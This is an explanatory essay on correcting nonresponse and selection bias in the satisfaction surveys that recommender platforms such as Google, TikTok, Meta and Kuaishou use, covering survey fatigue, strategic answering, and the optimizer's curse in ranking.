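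In *Recommendations as Treatments*, Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) applied this idea to recommender systems, where people tend to watch and rate films they expect to like. They proved that the weighted estimate is right on average if every user-item pair has some chance of producing a rating and those probabilities are known. Weighting cannot correct for a pair that has no chance of producing a rating, such as a bridge lecture and a viewer to whom the ranker would never show it.

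Schnabel and colleagues also distinguish systems that control which ratings they observe from those in which users decide. A survey involves both, because the platform decides whom to ask and users decide whether to reply. The platform can record the probability that it asks a person, but it can only estimate the probability that the person replies.

### Google's 2020 study

Christakopoulou and colleagues appear to have been the first to use inverse propensity weighting to correct for nonresponse in a recommender's satisfaction surveys. Google's users answered roughly 2% of the surveys they saw. The response rate rose with the satisfaction score, on a chart that covers average scores from about 3.75 to 4.75 and response rates from about 1% to 3.5%.

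An unanswered survey has no score, so the chart has to compare groups of surveys. Groups with more satisfied respondents have higher response rates, but this doesn't directly show that, of two people who watched the same video, the more satisfied one is more likely to reply. Christakopoulou and colleagues also suggest that people tend to answer only when they feel strongly, which would mean that angry viewers reply as well as delighted ones. However, most of the answers they collected were favourable.

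Their existing predictor was a neural network trained on the answered surveys. Its inputs describe the user (recent activity, favourite topics, location), the item (topic, age, popularity) and the context (device, time of day). They added a second output, or "head", which estimates the chance that this user will answer a survey about this item in this context. The two heads share a representation of the inputs but have separate later layers, and they are trained together.

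The response head can learn from every survey shown, including the unanswered 98%. The satisfaction head learns only from the answers, with each error divided by the response head's estimate:

loss = sum over answered surveys of (1/p̂) × error(S, Ŝ)

where p̂ is the estimated response propensity. If the predictor is equally wrong about two people, and one has a p̂ of 1% and the other of 3%, the first error adds three times as much to the loss.

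The response head was hard to train because only one survey in 50 was answered. Christakopoulou and colleagues discarded enough unanswered surveys to make the two kinds equally common. They then rescaled the model's estimates, since training on balanced data would put the typical propensity near 50% instead of 2%. This version learned faster and predicted responses better than one trained on the original data.

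Very small propensities cause another problem, because one careless answer with a p̂ of 0.1% would count as 1,000 people. Christakopoulou and colleagues therefore clipped the weights, using the 25th and 75th percentiles of the estimated propensities as limits. If those percentiles were 1% and 3%, no answer could count as more than 100 people or fewer than about 33. The answer with a p̂ of 0.1% would then get a tenth of its unclipped weight. Half of the estimates fall outside the limits by construction, so clipping gives up much of the correction for stability.

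In offline tests, the new predictor had a lower mean squared error than the old one for surveys with low estimated propensities and did no worse for surveys with high propensities. Google then used the two predictors to rank recommendations for live users. To see who benefited, Christakopoulou and colleagues sorted users into random buckets and divided the buckets into six groups by response rate, the lowest below 0.84% and the highest between 2.6% and 4.8%. Unsatisfying engagement fell significantly overall. It fell most in the groups with low response rates and rose slightly in the group with the highest rate.

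A slight loss among frequent responders is plausible, because the weights make the predictor fit them less closely. But the grouping is a weak way to identify reluctant users. A random bucket with many thousands of surveys should have a response rate close to the overall 2%, so the wide spread suggests that the buckets are small enough for a few habitual responders or luck to determine the rate. Christakopoulou and colleagues also do not define "unsatisfying engagement". If it comes from survey answers, it has the same nonresponse problem as the training data.

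### What the weights can't correct

Christakopoulou and colleagues describe the survey answers they use as missing not at random. However, they base their weights on observed features, which removes only the bias that those features explain. None of the features they name records how the person reacted to the video they were asked about.

The example of the video with followers shows how much bias can remain after weighting. Suppose this time that 3% of satisfied people and 1% of dissatisfied people reply in both groups. The platform receives 120 favourable and 10 unfavourable answers from followers, and 30 favourable and 40 unfavourable answers from the others. The response rates are 2.6% and 1.4%, and the platform weights each group's answers by the inverse of its rate. This lowers the estimated share of satisfied people from 75% to 68%, but the true share is 50%.

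Even that improvement may not help ranking much, because the ranker uses one Ŝ for a follower and another for a stranger, and weighting may change neither. All the followers' answers have the same weight, so the favourable share among them stays at 92%, when it should be 80%. Among strangers, it likewise stays at 43% instead of 20%. If the predictor can already distinguish the two groups, it will learn these wrong figures with or without weights.

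Weights can still help a predictor that is too simple to fit every group well, by making it fit the reluctant groups more closely. That could explain Google's offline result even if the bias due to people's opinions didn't change. A flexible enough predictor with the same features doesn't need the weights if answers are missing at random given those features. When answers are missing for reasons the features don't capture, weighting doesn't remove the bias.

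Offline tests can't reveal the remaining bias because they measure error only on people who replied. In the example, predictions of 92% and 43% would match the held-out answers perfectly. Schnabel and colleagues showed how badly such a test can go wrong, using film ratings for which they knew every true value. They revealed about 5% of the ratings, with the chance of revealing each one depending on its value, and compared two predictors that each made only one kind of mistake. One predicted five stars for some films whose true rating was one, while the other predicted five stars for the same number of films whose true rating was four.

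| Average error in stars | True error | On the revealed ratings | After weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls some one-star films five-star | 0.102 | 0.011 | 0.102 |
| Calls some four-star films five-star | 0.026 | 0.173 | 0.026 |

The revealed ratings included so few one-star films that the worse predictor looked about sixteen times more accurate than the better one. Weighting each rating by the inverse of its probability of being revealed corrected the comparison. Schnabel and colleagues knew those probabilities because they had set them, but no platform knows the true probability that a user will answer a survey.

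### Later corrections at TikTok and Meta

TikTok uses the same basic correction as Google, but with a separate network instead of a second head. This "survey-submit model" estimates the chance that a user will submit an answer to each type of survey. Yu and colleagues report that one of its most important features is how many surveys the user has submitted before. When they train the satisfaction predictor, they weight each answer by the inverse of its estimated chance of being submitted.

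With the weights, the predictor's AUC for the satisfaction survey rose from 0.742 to 0.766. In the quarter of cases with the lowest estimated propensity to answer, it rose from 0.71 to 0.855. Yu and colleagues conclude that the correction helps to model people who are reluctant to answer, but everyone in the test had answered, including those in the lowest quarter. That quarter also contributes the fewest answers for its size, and the paper gives no margins of error.

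Another of their comparisons suggests that the weights add little once the predictor is good enough. They had also improved the network with modules that make better use of its most important features. Adding the weights to this improved version raised the AUC for satisfaction only from 0.7720 to 0.7722. The order of videos within each user's feed, again judged by engagement, improved slightly more, from 0.712 to 0.717. One would expect roughly this result if the weights had mainly been compensating for a predictor that fit some groups poorly.

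Large errors remained for a survey about sexual content. In the lowest quarter, the average predicted rate of complaints was 74% below the actual rate before the correction and 46% below it afterwards. In the next quarter up, the average prediction went from 63% below the actual rate to 25% above it. These figures cover only people who replied, so the error for people who didn't reply could be larger or smaller.

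Yu and colleagues also applied the weights to the results of a live experiment. Complaints about sexual content fell by 1.44% in the raw answers and by 3.9% after weighting. They take the larger drop as support for the method. However, the same survey-submit model supplied the weights for training and evaluation, so a systematic error in its estimates would affect both the predictor and the measure of its success.

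Bakhshi and colleagues used covariate balancing propensity scores at Meta. An ordinary response model tries to predict who will reply, and small misfits can leave the weighted respondents different from the people they are supposed to represent. The balancing method chooses the propensities so that the two groups also match on selected features (the covariates). Bakhshi and colleagues checked the match with the standardized mean difference:

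SMD = (difference between the two averages) / (standard deviation of the feature)

The averages differed by less than 0.1 standard deviations for every feature. For example, if time on the platform had a standard deviation of 30 months, the averages would differ by less than three months. The researchers also trimmed extreme propensities.

The check confirms that respondents resemble the target population in the features that Bakhshi and colleagues selected, which were age group, region, time on the platform, and levels of engagement and consumption. These all describe the user rather than the video, so two answers from one person would get about the same weight whatever the videos were. Such weights can correct for too many frequent users among the respondents, but not for a comedian's disappointed viewers not answering. TikTok's response model, like Google's, does include features of the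 video, although those alone wouldn't correct for the missing viewers either.

It is also unclear whether Meta applied the correction in its ranker. The training loss that Bakhshi and colleagues give for their deployed predictor weights every answer equally. Meta says it weights responses to its Facebook Reels interest survey to correct for sampling and nonresponse, but it doesn't explain how. The company says the problems it still has to solve include bias in survey sampling and delivery, and poor service to people with little engagement history.

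### When a new ranker changes who replies

Platforms often judge a new ranker by survey answers in a randomized experiment. Randomization makes the users with the new ranker and those with the old one alike at the start, but a different feed can change who replies. The average answers can then differ between the two groups even if people in both are equally satisfied.

Yildiz and colleagues at Google simulated such an experiment 5,000 times, with about 5,000 people in each arm. They made satisfaction the same in both arms. But in the arm with the new version, a trait that made people more satisfied also made them more likely to reply, while in the other arm it had no effect on replying. The response rates were 15% and 9%, and the raw answers showed a false difference of 7 percentage points in satisfaction.

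Yildiz and colleagues tried several corrections. Outcome regression uses the respondents' features to estimate the answers of everyone in the arm. The doubly robust method combines this regression with inverse propensity weighting, and adversarial balancing adjusts the weights until a classifier cannot reliably distinguish respondents from the whole arm. The table gives the average bias across all runs and the median error of a single run, in percentage points. In the harder version of the test, they replaced the real causes of satisfaction and response with distorted versions.

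| Method | Bias, causes known | Typical error, causes known | Bias, causes distorted | Typical error, causes distorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 5.7 | 5.8 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Outcome regression | 0.1 | 6.1 | 3.0 | 10 |
| Doubly robust | −0.2 | 6.1 | 0.6 | 9.6 |
| Adversarial balancing | 2.8 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

Even with the real causes, which a platform never has, inverse propensity weighting removed only about a fifth of the false difference. Outcome regression removed nearly all of it on average, but with only about 750 answers in one arm and 450 in the other, a typical run was still off by 6 points. Larger experiments would reduce this random error, but not the bias from missing or distorted features.

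A narrower question is how much happier the people who replied under the new version were than they would have been under the old one. In the simulation, an ordinary regression that controlled for the distorted features estimated this with a typical error of 2.8 points. But the result applies only to people who answer surveys, who may be one user in ten or fewer.

The gains that platforms report from survey-based ranking are often much smaller than 7 points, so small changes in response could produce them. In the example where 3% of satisfied people and 1% of dissatisfied people reply, raising the satisfied people's response rate alone to 3.12% would move the favourable share of answers from 75% to 75.7%. That is about the size of the larger improvement in "satisfied" answers that Li and colleagues measured at Kuaishou. Meta's 5.4% increase in high ratings would take a bigger shift in response,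 but its post doesn't give the response rates of the two arms. Either gain may be real, but a reader would need those rates to judge how much of it came from a change in who replied.

### How ranking compounds the bias

In an ordinary opinion poll, nonresponse only distorts the estimate. When a ranker uses the estimate to decide what people see next, nonresponse also affects which videos the platform can ask about.

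Suppose the ranker has scored the comedian's clip at 75% and the repair tutorial at 60%. It shows the clip more often, so the platform shows more surveys about it. If the platform shows another 100,000 surveys and people respond as before, 1,500 of the 2,000 new answers will be favourable. The predictor will then have eleven times as much evidence for the wrong score. The extra answers reduce random error but not this bias.

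If the ranker gives a good video too low a score, few people see it, so hardly anyone can give the survey answers that would raise the score. An overrated video reaches many viewers, and its score could fall if the disappointed ones answer the survey.

When there are many candidates, the ranker also selects for response bias. Suppose 100 videos each satisfy exactly half of their viewers. For some videos, satisfied and dissatisfied viewers are equally likely to reply, while for others the satisfied are up to three times as likely. The share of replies that report satisfaction then ranges from 50% to 75%. The top ten rank highest only because their dissatisfied viewers are the least likely to reply relative to their satisfied ones.

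Response rates also differ between groups of users. If a platform surveys 10,000 people in a group with a 0.5% response rate and 10,000 in a group with a 4% rate, it gets 50 answers from the first and 400 from the second. If the groups' tastes differ, the predictor mostly fits the second group and extrapolates to the first. Its errors for the first group can go in either direction, but a ranker that picks the highest scores will favour overestimates. Surveying the first group eight times as often would even out the number of answers, but asking people too often can lower their response rate further, and the extra answers wouldn't make the sample more typical of those who don't respond.

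Platforms can do more about the steps they control. They could reserve a few places in the feed for randomly chosen videos and survey a random share of those views, including skipped ones. Every video would then have a known chance of a survey, which Schnabel and colleagues require for that part of the correction. However, people would see some videos they probably won't like.

Choosing videos at random for a survey doesn't ensure that users respond. Christakopoulou and colleagues note that ideal data would require an intervention that made every user respond. A platform could approximate this by paying a random sample of users to rate everything in their feed for a day and comparing their ratings with the ordinary survey answers. Payment might change how people answer, and some would still refuse, but the comparison would directly estimate the bias in the ordinary answers. None of the papers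 on the corrections at Google, TikTok and Meta describes such a test.

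## Survey fatigue and changes in how people answer

Whether someone replies to a survey, and how carefully, also depends on how often the platform has asked before. Survey fatigue is the loss of willingness or effort that comes from too many questions. It takes several forms:

- Ignoring: the person scrolls past this survey but may answer the next one.
- Dropping out: the person stops answering surveys altogether.
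- Careless answering: the person replies without considering the question, perhaps by always tapping the same option or whichever comes first.

Ignored surveys and dropouts leave gaps in the data, but a careless answer goes into the predictor's training data and looks like any other. A feed survey often has only one question, so the platform has to look for carelessness across a person's surveys. Someone who has chosen the top option ten times in a row may be careless or may like what they watch. To tell which, the platform could occasionally reverse the order of the options, because a person who always taps the first one would then switch from the best rating to the worst.

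Panel conditioning is a change in people's answers or behaviour caused by answering repeatedly, even if they still take the questions seriously. For example, a woman who keeps answering "Was this video worth your time?" may begin to notice how many videos weren't, and then give lower ratings or watch less, although the videos are no worse than before. Researchers don't always separate panel conditioning from fatigue. Partheymüller, Kritzinger and Wagner (2025), in *The AUTNES Online Panel Study 2017–2024*, count reduced diligence as a form of panel conditioning, along with greater familiarity with the questions and more extreme attitudes.

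### Evidence from research studies

Platforms have not published data on how reply rates or answer quality change as they survey the same people more. TikTok found that past answers help to predict whether someone will reply, but this could just reflect a group of habitual responders. The closest evidence comes from experience sampling, also called ecological momentary assessment, in which a phone or watch prompts volunteers to report their mood, pain or activities, often several times a day.

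People answer fewer surveys as the months pass. In *Compliance Trends in a 14-Week Ecological Momentary Assessment Study*, which followed undergraduates who drink alcohol, the share of surveys completed fell from 88.9% in the first week to 70% in the last. It fell by about 3.1 percentage points a week among the poorest responders and by only 0.3 among the best. If the researchers grouped people by how much they answered overall, the grouping itself would produce some of that difference. Even so, the most reliable participants supplied a growing share of the data.

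Asking more often within a day seems to matter less. Hasselhorn, Ottenstein and Lischetzke (2021), in *The effects of assessment intensity on participant burden, compliance, within-person variance*, randomly assigned 313 students to three or nine questionnaires a day for a week. Those given nine found the study more burdensome, but they didn't miss a larger share of the prompts, and their mood ratings varied as much as the other group's. Five earlier experiments also found no effect of frequency on missed prompts. Comparisons between studies are less consistent. According to *Compliance With Mobile Ecological Momentary Assessment Protocols in Children and Adolescents*, young people without a clinical condition answered about 92% of prompts in studies with two or three a day and about 75% in studies with more. Among clinical participants, the response rate was highest in the studies with the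 most prompts, but there were only two such studies. Because studies also differ in many other ways, the experiments are better evidence, at least for periods of a week or two.

In a second experiment, Hasselhorn and colleagues gave 282 students either 33 or 82 questions three times a day for two weeks. Students given the longer questionnaire didn't feel more burdened or miss more prompts, but each student's mood ratings varied less from one occasion to the next and were less strongly linked to sociable behaviour. A platform that tracked only reply rates and user complaints would miss such a loss of data quality.

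Other studies found that answers got worse while people kept replying. *Understanding the Relationship Between Ecological Momentary Assessment Methods, Sensed Behavior, and Responsiveness* (Cook, Walker and colleagues, 2025) combined nine studies with 454 participants, most of them older adults, and about 146,000 prompts. People answered about 80% of the prompts, but their answers varied less and were more often close to their most common answer in the second half of a study than in the first. Cook and colleagues call such answers careless, although a person whose days are much alike could give them honestly.

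Faster answers can also be a sign of survey fatigue. Stone, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures*, show that 706 American adults took 32% less time to answer by the end of a week, with most of the drop in the first nine prompts. Practice alone could explain that. But Stone and colleagues also cite a study in which the share of implausibly fast answers rose from 3% to 8% over 49 prompts, and another in which teenagers' reports of their time on social media matched the measured time less closely as the study went on. They stress that such changes don't occur in every study.

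They also describe changes that laziness doesn't explain. People often report stronger feelings in the first few surveys than in later ones, for no apparent reason. A very intense experience can also widen the range of feelings a person takes the scale to cover. After seeing the best film of her life in March, a viewer may give four stars in April to the kind of video she gave five in February.

The best evidence against strong fatigue comes from the Austrian election panel, which surveyed about 3,000 people in each of 23 rounds over seven years. Partheymüller and colleagues compared newcomers with veterans in the last round on seven measures of answer quality. Veterans were slightly less likely to fail an attention check, by about six percentage points for every 20 rounds completed. They were no more likely to rush, to say "don't know" or to give the same answer to every item in a grid.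 However, people who got bored may have quit years earlier, leaving only conscientious veterans to compare. The rounds were also sometimes more than a year apart. *The Rutgers Omnibus Study* notes that panel conditioning is most likely when surveys come a month apart or less, and that the evidence on longer gaps is mixed.

At the rates that Li and colleagues report for Kuaishou, someone who watches 200 videos a day answers at most about seven feed surveys a year, probably too few for much panel conditioning. But this viewer also dismisses more than 350 a year and isn't paid to read them. Most of the volunteers in these studies had agreed to take part for money, and they answered most of their prompts, so their results are weak evidence of how quickly unpaid viewers learn to swipe a survey away without reading it.

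### How often to ask

Li and colleagues say Kuaishou shows so few questionnaires because they interrupt people. Fewer than one in 50 gets a click, so each answer takes at least 50 interruptions. Kapil and colleagues say they collected ratings for only 5,000 of Pinterest's billions of images because the company has a policy of not "bombarding" its users with survey requests. They also argue that a company should pay human reviewers to judge fairly objective matters, such as whether an image breaks the rules, and save users' attention for questions of taste. Neither company's policy, as described, limits how many surveys one person gets. Kuaishou's 0.5% is an average over video views, so its heaviest viewers get the most questionnaires.

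If a platform asks more often, it gets more answers to train on, but they may be worse. Suppose a careless answer has nothing to do with the video, and careless answers vary about as much as honest ones. If a share c of all answers is careless, the difference between two videos' average ratings shrinks by the factor 1 − c. The number of answers needed to detect a difference grows with the square of the shrinkage, so n answers are worth roughly

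n × (1 − c)²

honest ones. With 10,000 answers, 3% of them careless, the platform has the equivalent of about 9,400. Suppose it doubles the number of surveys, people reply at the same rate, and the careless share rises to 8%, as in the study of implausibly fast answers. It then has the equivalent of about 16,900. The careless share would have to reach 31% to cancel the gain. But if the reply rate also halves, the platform is left with about 8,500, fewer than before, and has interrupted people twice as often.

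Careless answers can also favour particular videos. Suppose 40% of the people who answer about a video of rain sounds are half asleep and tap the top option to get rid of the question. If half of the others are satisfied, the video appears to satisfy 70%, and more surveys of the same kind would not correct that figure.

Surveying users less often burdens them less but makes the feed rely more on predicted answers. If Kuaishou halved its surveys, a new kind of video would get fewer than five answers per 100,000 views. Platforms could instead keep the number of surveys fixed and choose more carefully where to use them. Cunningham and colleagues suggest collecting extra answers about the kinds of content, or from the kinds of users, for which predictions are poor.

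### The answer scale and the wording

Even an attentive answer carries little information if nearly everyone chooses the same option. The surplus of 4s and 5s on platforms' five-point scales is a ceiling effect, meaning that the scale has no room above "good" to separate good videos from excellent ones. If 90 of 100 viewers gave the top rating to a pleasant quiz clip, and the same share gave it to a superb documentary, the predictor would tend to give them similar scores.

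Four of the five options in YouTube's survey were positive, which gave viewers more ways to distinguish good videos from excellent ones. The same viewers might call the documentary "absolutely outstanding" five times as often as the quiz clip. *Designing Informative Rating Systems* (2018) reports a randomized trial that supports this approach in another setting, a large online labour market where clients rate freelancers after a job. Scales with mostly positive phrases curbed the inflation of ratings and made them much more informative. Clients may have had social reasons for generosity that don't apply to a private survey about a video, but in both settings a scale with too few positive options makes it hard to separate good from excellent.

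The drawback of having only one negative option is that bored viewers and disgusted viewers both have to choose "not good". A platform that mainly wants to find bad videos would need more negative options.

Kuaishou's questionnaire offers "Uncertain" as well as "Satisfied" and "Dissatisfied", so that people who can't decide don't have to guess. But tired people may also choose it to save effort. Stone and colleagues cite interviews with participants in a study lasting many months, who coped with the burden by answering quickly and whose answers became more neutral.

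Small changes in wording can change the answers too. Cunningham and colleagues describe a workshop where several participants said that asking people whether a post makes them angry often gives quite different results from asking whether it would anger others. Survey researchers have long used indirect questions like the second because people may not want to admit something about themselves. However, people answering the indirect question have to guess about others, so a calm reader can truthfully answer no to the first question and yes to the second. A ranker would treat the post differently depending on which answer it used.

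Platforms also choose survey wordings based on the answers they get. Several platforms at the workshop had tested questions to find ones whose answers correlated with their existing quality measures. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company picked the wording "good for the world" because the answers tracked its measures of misinformation. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a company could look for an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial change to the ranking. If a company chooses a wording because the answers agree with an existing measure, that agreement isn't independent evidence that the measure is right.

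### Answering to steer the feed

Some survey questions come close to asking users how to change their feed. Facebook has asked people whether they want to see more or fewer posts like a given post, and platforms have used "see more" and "see less" both as survey answers and as controls that change the feed. Users who know or suspect that their answers affect the ranking may choose the answer they expect to improve their feed the most, regardless of what they thought of the post.

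No published study appears to have measured whether people change their answers to feed surveys to influence what they are shown, but there is good evidence that they change their likes and listening time for this reason. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues built a music player and analysed the behaviour of 657 people who used it for two five-minute sessions. The player chose songs at random throughout. Before the second session, the researchers told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to listening time. The first group liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, and the second group 6.4.

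Participants probably weren't just doing what they thought the researchers wanted. The group given instructions about listening time used likes less than people who got no information about the algorithm, even though those instructions didn't mention likes. Participants who expected personal recommendations at the end also rated 3.6 more songs than those who didn't. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said they deliberately shape their recommendations on real platforms. Some ignore things they like so they won't get too many of them.

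Some people also try to influence what others see. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026), 32 of 100 users of recommendation platforms said they had interacted with content, or avoided it, for this purpose. This finding, too, is about ordinary interactions, not survey answers.

People have fewer chances to steer their feeds with surveys than with likes. A fan can like every video by a favourite singer but can't make a survey appear, and someone who answers seven surveys a year has little influence over their own feed. Steering seems most likely when the question mentions future posts.

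A strategic answer is still S, the answer the person would give, so a perfect predictor would reproduce it. But answering strategically can move S closer to well-being or further from it. If a man who stays up late watching football highlights says that they don't match his interests at all, he misreports his taste but moves S closer to his well-being, because a feed without highlights would let him sleep. A fan who gives five stars to a singer's dull video to support the singer moves S further from the video's worth to her. In both cases, the predictor also applies what it learned to other people, who may watch highlights for ten minutes at lunch or have never heard of the singer.

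### When average scores rise for a year

A platform's average survey score can rise for a year because the feed has improved or because dissatisfied users have stopped answering. The table shows how both explanations can produce the same totals.

| | January | December: the dissatisfied answer less | December: people are more satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys shown | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
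| People who are truly satisfied | 50% | 50% | 67% |
| Reply rate of the satisfied | 2% | 2% | 1.5% |
| Reply rate of the dissatisfied | 2% | 1% | 1.5% |
| Favourable answers | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Unfavourable answers | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Apparent satisfaction | 50% | 67% | 67% |

The overall reply rate falls from 2% to 1.5% under either explanation, so the platform can't use its totals to tell which is correct, however many surveys it shows.

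Platforms do track such averages. Yu and colleagues say that TikTok uses a "survey like rate" to measure overall satisfaction, and that it correlates strongly with the number of daily users. This is some evidence that the score doesn't rise only because unhappy people leave, since the number of users should then fall as the score rises. But unhappy people could also stay and stop answering, which on a growing app would make the score rise along with the number of users.

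The platform could use records of each person's surveys to compare how often people who gave favourable and unfavourable answers in January replied in December. If opinions are fairly stable and the dissatisfied have stopped answering, the unfavourable group would reply half as often as the favourable group. If the feed has really improved, the two groups would reply at about the same rate, and many people in the unfavourable group would now give favourable answers. Since so few people answer twice, the comparison needs a very large number of users.

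The platform could test for fatigue more directly with an experiment. In January it could randomly exempt a small share of users from all surveys, and in December survey them along with everyone else. If repeated surveys had made dissatisfied users less likely to reply, the exempt group would reply at the old rate of 2%, and only half of its answers would be favourable. If users had actually become more satisfied, about 67% of the exempt group's answers would be favourable, as in the rest of the sample.

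If dissatisfied people had stopped answering for another reason, such as distrust of the company, those in the exempt group would ignore their first survey too, so the group wouldn't reveal the problem. The platform would then have to pay a random sample of users, including those who had ignored its ordinary surveys, to answer in January and again in December.

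## What happens when a ranker picks the highest predictions

Sparse data, missing answers and careless replies all leave errors in Ŝ. A short argument suggests that a ranker then makes matters worse:

1. Ŝ contains error.
2. The ranker selects items with a high Ŝ.
3. It therefore selects for errors that raise Ŝ, as well as for a high S.
4. The items it chooses therefore disappoint: people's answers about them are lower on average than predicted.

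The first premise is safe, given the typical correlation of about 0.2 that one platform reported to Cunningham and colleagues. The second holds to the extent that the value function weights Ŝ. The third doesn't follow from these two, because some kinds of error cancel out among the high-scoring items. Even where the whole argument holds, it doesn't show that the feed does harm, because a feed can fall short of its predictions and still please people more than the feed it replaced.

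### Calibrated predictions

Suppose a predictor knows only a video's topic. Viewers like 70% of gardening videos and 50% of car videos, so the predictor gives every gardening video 0.7 and every car video 0.5. It is wrong about each viewing, since a person either likes a video or doesn't. Yet if the ranker shows only gardening videos, people like 70% of them, as predicted.

The predictor in this example is calibrated, which in symbols means

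E[S | Ŝ = x] = x for every x.

Among all the items with a given score, the overestimates and underestimates balance. They therefore also balance among all the items above any cut-off, so the chosen items are, on average, as good as predicted. *Designing Customer Feedback for Subscription Boxes* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a company that picks a fixed number of products for its customers. If the company estimates each product's value by its expected value given the ratings so far, the value of the chosen set equals, on average, the sum of its estimates, and no other choice based on the same ratings has a higher expected value. This assumes that the company's statistical model is correct.

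A weak predictor still has a cost, which is that the ranker gains little by using it. Put the true answers on a scale with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and assume that predictions and answers follow a normal distribution. The top 1% of items by Ŝ then lie on average 2.67 standard deviations up in prediction. Their true answers are higher than average by only

correlation × 2.67 = 0.2 × 2.67 ≈ 0.53.

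A perfect predictor would have found items with true answers averaging 2.67, so the ranker gets a fifth of the possible gain. An answer of 0.53 is higher than about 70% of all answers. If the predictor is calibrated, its predictions have a standard deviation of only 0.2, and the top 1% of them average 0.53, which matches the average true answer for those items.

This shortfall is the regressional effect in its mildest form. Choosing from more candidates raises the average true answer, but slowly. With such a predictor, the candidate with the highest prediction has an average true answer of 0.50 when chosen from 100 candidates, 0.65 from 1,000, and 0.77 from 10,000.

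### The optimizer's curse

Estimates can be unbiased without being calibrated. An estimate is unbiased if its errors would average zero over many attempts to measure the same item. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that, for decisions in general, picking the option with the highest unbiased estimate still leads to disappointment on average. If three options are all worth exactly 0 and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85, so whoever picks it should expect to be disappointed by 0.85. With 30 equal options the figure is about 2.0, and with 1,000 it is about 3.2.

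The disappointment shrinks if the options really differ, because the highest estimate then belongs to the best option more often. But it shrinks more slowly than the original paper stated. *Correction to “The Optimizer's Curse”* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced the paper's figures because of a simulation error. When neighbouring options differ by 1, the expected disappointment is 0.54 instead of 0.22, although the choice is right 73% of the time. When they differ by 2, the expected disappointment is 0.21 instead of 0.05.

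An average of a few ratings is a typical unbiased estimate. Suppose that images' true average ratings have a standard deviation of 0.4 stars, and that averages of ten ratings are off by 0.3 stars. The measured averages then have a standard deviation of 0.5, since 0.4² + 0.3² = 0.5². The top 1% of images by measured average appear to be 1.33 stars better than the typical image. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives the formula for what to expect instead when both the true values and the errors are normally distributed. If the errors average zero, it reduces to:

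expected true value = mean + (measured value − mean) × Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(error))

Here the fraction is 0.16/0.25, or 0.64, so the top images are actually about 0.85 stars better than the typical one, and almost half a star of their apparent lead was due to chance.

Smith and Winkler recommend making this adjustment before choosing, by combining each estimate with a prior expectation. The adjusted estimates are calibrated if those expectations are sound. If every image has ten ratings, the adjustment multiplies every lead by 0.64 and doesn't change the images' order, so a ranker that used only these ratings would show the same images either way. In a value function with other terms, the unadjusted ratings would count for more than they should, but the platform could fix that by reducing their weight.

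Unequal errors cause more trouble because they can put images in the wrong order. Suppose one image averages 1.5 stars above the mean after two ratings, and another averages 1 star above it after ten. The error variance is 0.45 with two ratings and 0.09 with ten, so the multiplier is 0.26 for the first image and 0.64 for the second. The first image is therefore expected to be 0.39 stars above the mean and the second 0.64, but ranking by measured average puts the first image higher. No single weight on the ratings can correct this, because the two images need different adjustments.

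### Ten unfamiliar videos among a thousand

Survey predictors are in this position whenever they score a kind of video that few people have answered questions about. Suppose a ranker has 1,000 candidates for a viewer. Of these, 990 are of familiar kinds, and their predictions are calibrated with a standard deviation of 0.2, as in the earlier example. The other ten are in a new format that the predictor has no useful information about. Their true answers are all 0, the average, but the predictor's features happen to give them extreme scores, so their predictions are pure error with a standard deviation of 0.6.

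The table shows what the ranker gets on average if it picks the highest predictions.

| Videos picked | Unfamiliar videos among them | Average prediction | Average true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 100 | 3.3 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Top 10 | 2.1 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Top 1 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.15 |

The unfamiliar videos are 1% of the candidates, but they take about two of the top ten places, and one of them comes first 78% of the time. Narrowing the selection from the top hundred to the top ten improves it, but narrowing it further to the first video makes it worse, because the highest prediction usually belongs to a video that the predictor has no information about. Without the ten unfamiliar videos, the average true answer would be 0.53 for the top ten and 0.65 for the first video.

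The same example also shows the extremal effect, in which a relationship that held over the ordinary range of scores fails at the highest ones. A video with a predicted score of 0.6 has an expected true answer of 0.51, because most videos with that score are familiar. At 0.8 the expected answer is 0.16, and at 0.9 it is 0.03. Familiar videos almost never score that high, so nearly all of the predictor's highest scores are mistakes.

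The problem only lowers the correlation between predictions and true answers across all 1,000 videos from 0.20 to 0.19, so the platform would have to check the highest predictions separately to find it. About 300 answers on top-ten videos would be enough to detect the gap between 0.61 and 0.43 reliably, if the people who replied were typical.

### When a calibration check passes and the ranker still disappoints

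Predictions that are calibrated on past answers can still be wrong for the videos the ranker picks. One reason is that the value function contains other terms. Suppose that half of the videos with an Ŝ of 0.5 have sensational thumbnails, and that these satisfy viewers 40% of the time, while the rest do so 60% of the time. The score of 0.5 is right for the group as a whole. But the ranker adds predicted clicks, which favour the sensational half, so most of the videos it picks from this group satisfy viewers only 40% of the time. To detect this error, the platform has to check whether Ŝ is right among videos with the same predicted clicks and watch time.

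Past answers also come mainly from the kinds of video that the old ranker showed. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) proves that a decision rule can seem to bring large gains that don't exist, even if the underlying model is accurate, stable and calibrated on historical data. One cause is regularization, the standard practice of pulling a model's uncertain estimates towards a default value to keep it from overreacting to a few examples.

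In a feed, this could happen to a viewer who is hard to please. She likes 30% of the videos of familiar kinds that the ranker could show her, and the predictor estimates this correctly. She would like only 20% of the videos of a new kind, but the predictor has few answers about them and pulls its estimate towards the overall average of 50%. The ranker then fills her feed with the new kind. Past answers wouldn't reveal the error, because the old ranker rarely showed her such videos. Training a second predictor on separate answers wouldn't help, because it would also pull its estimate towards 50%.

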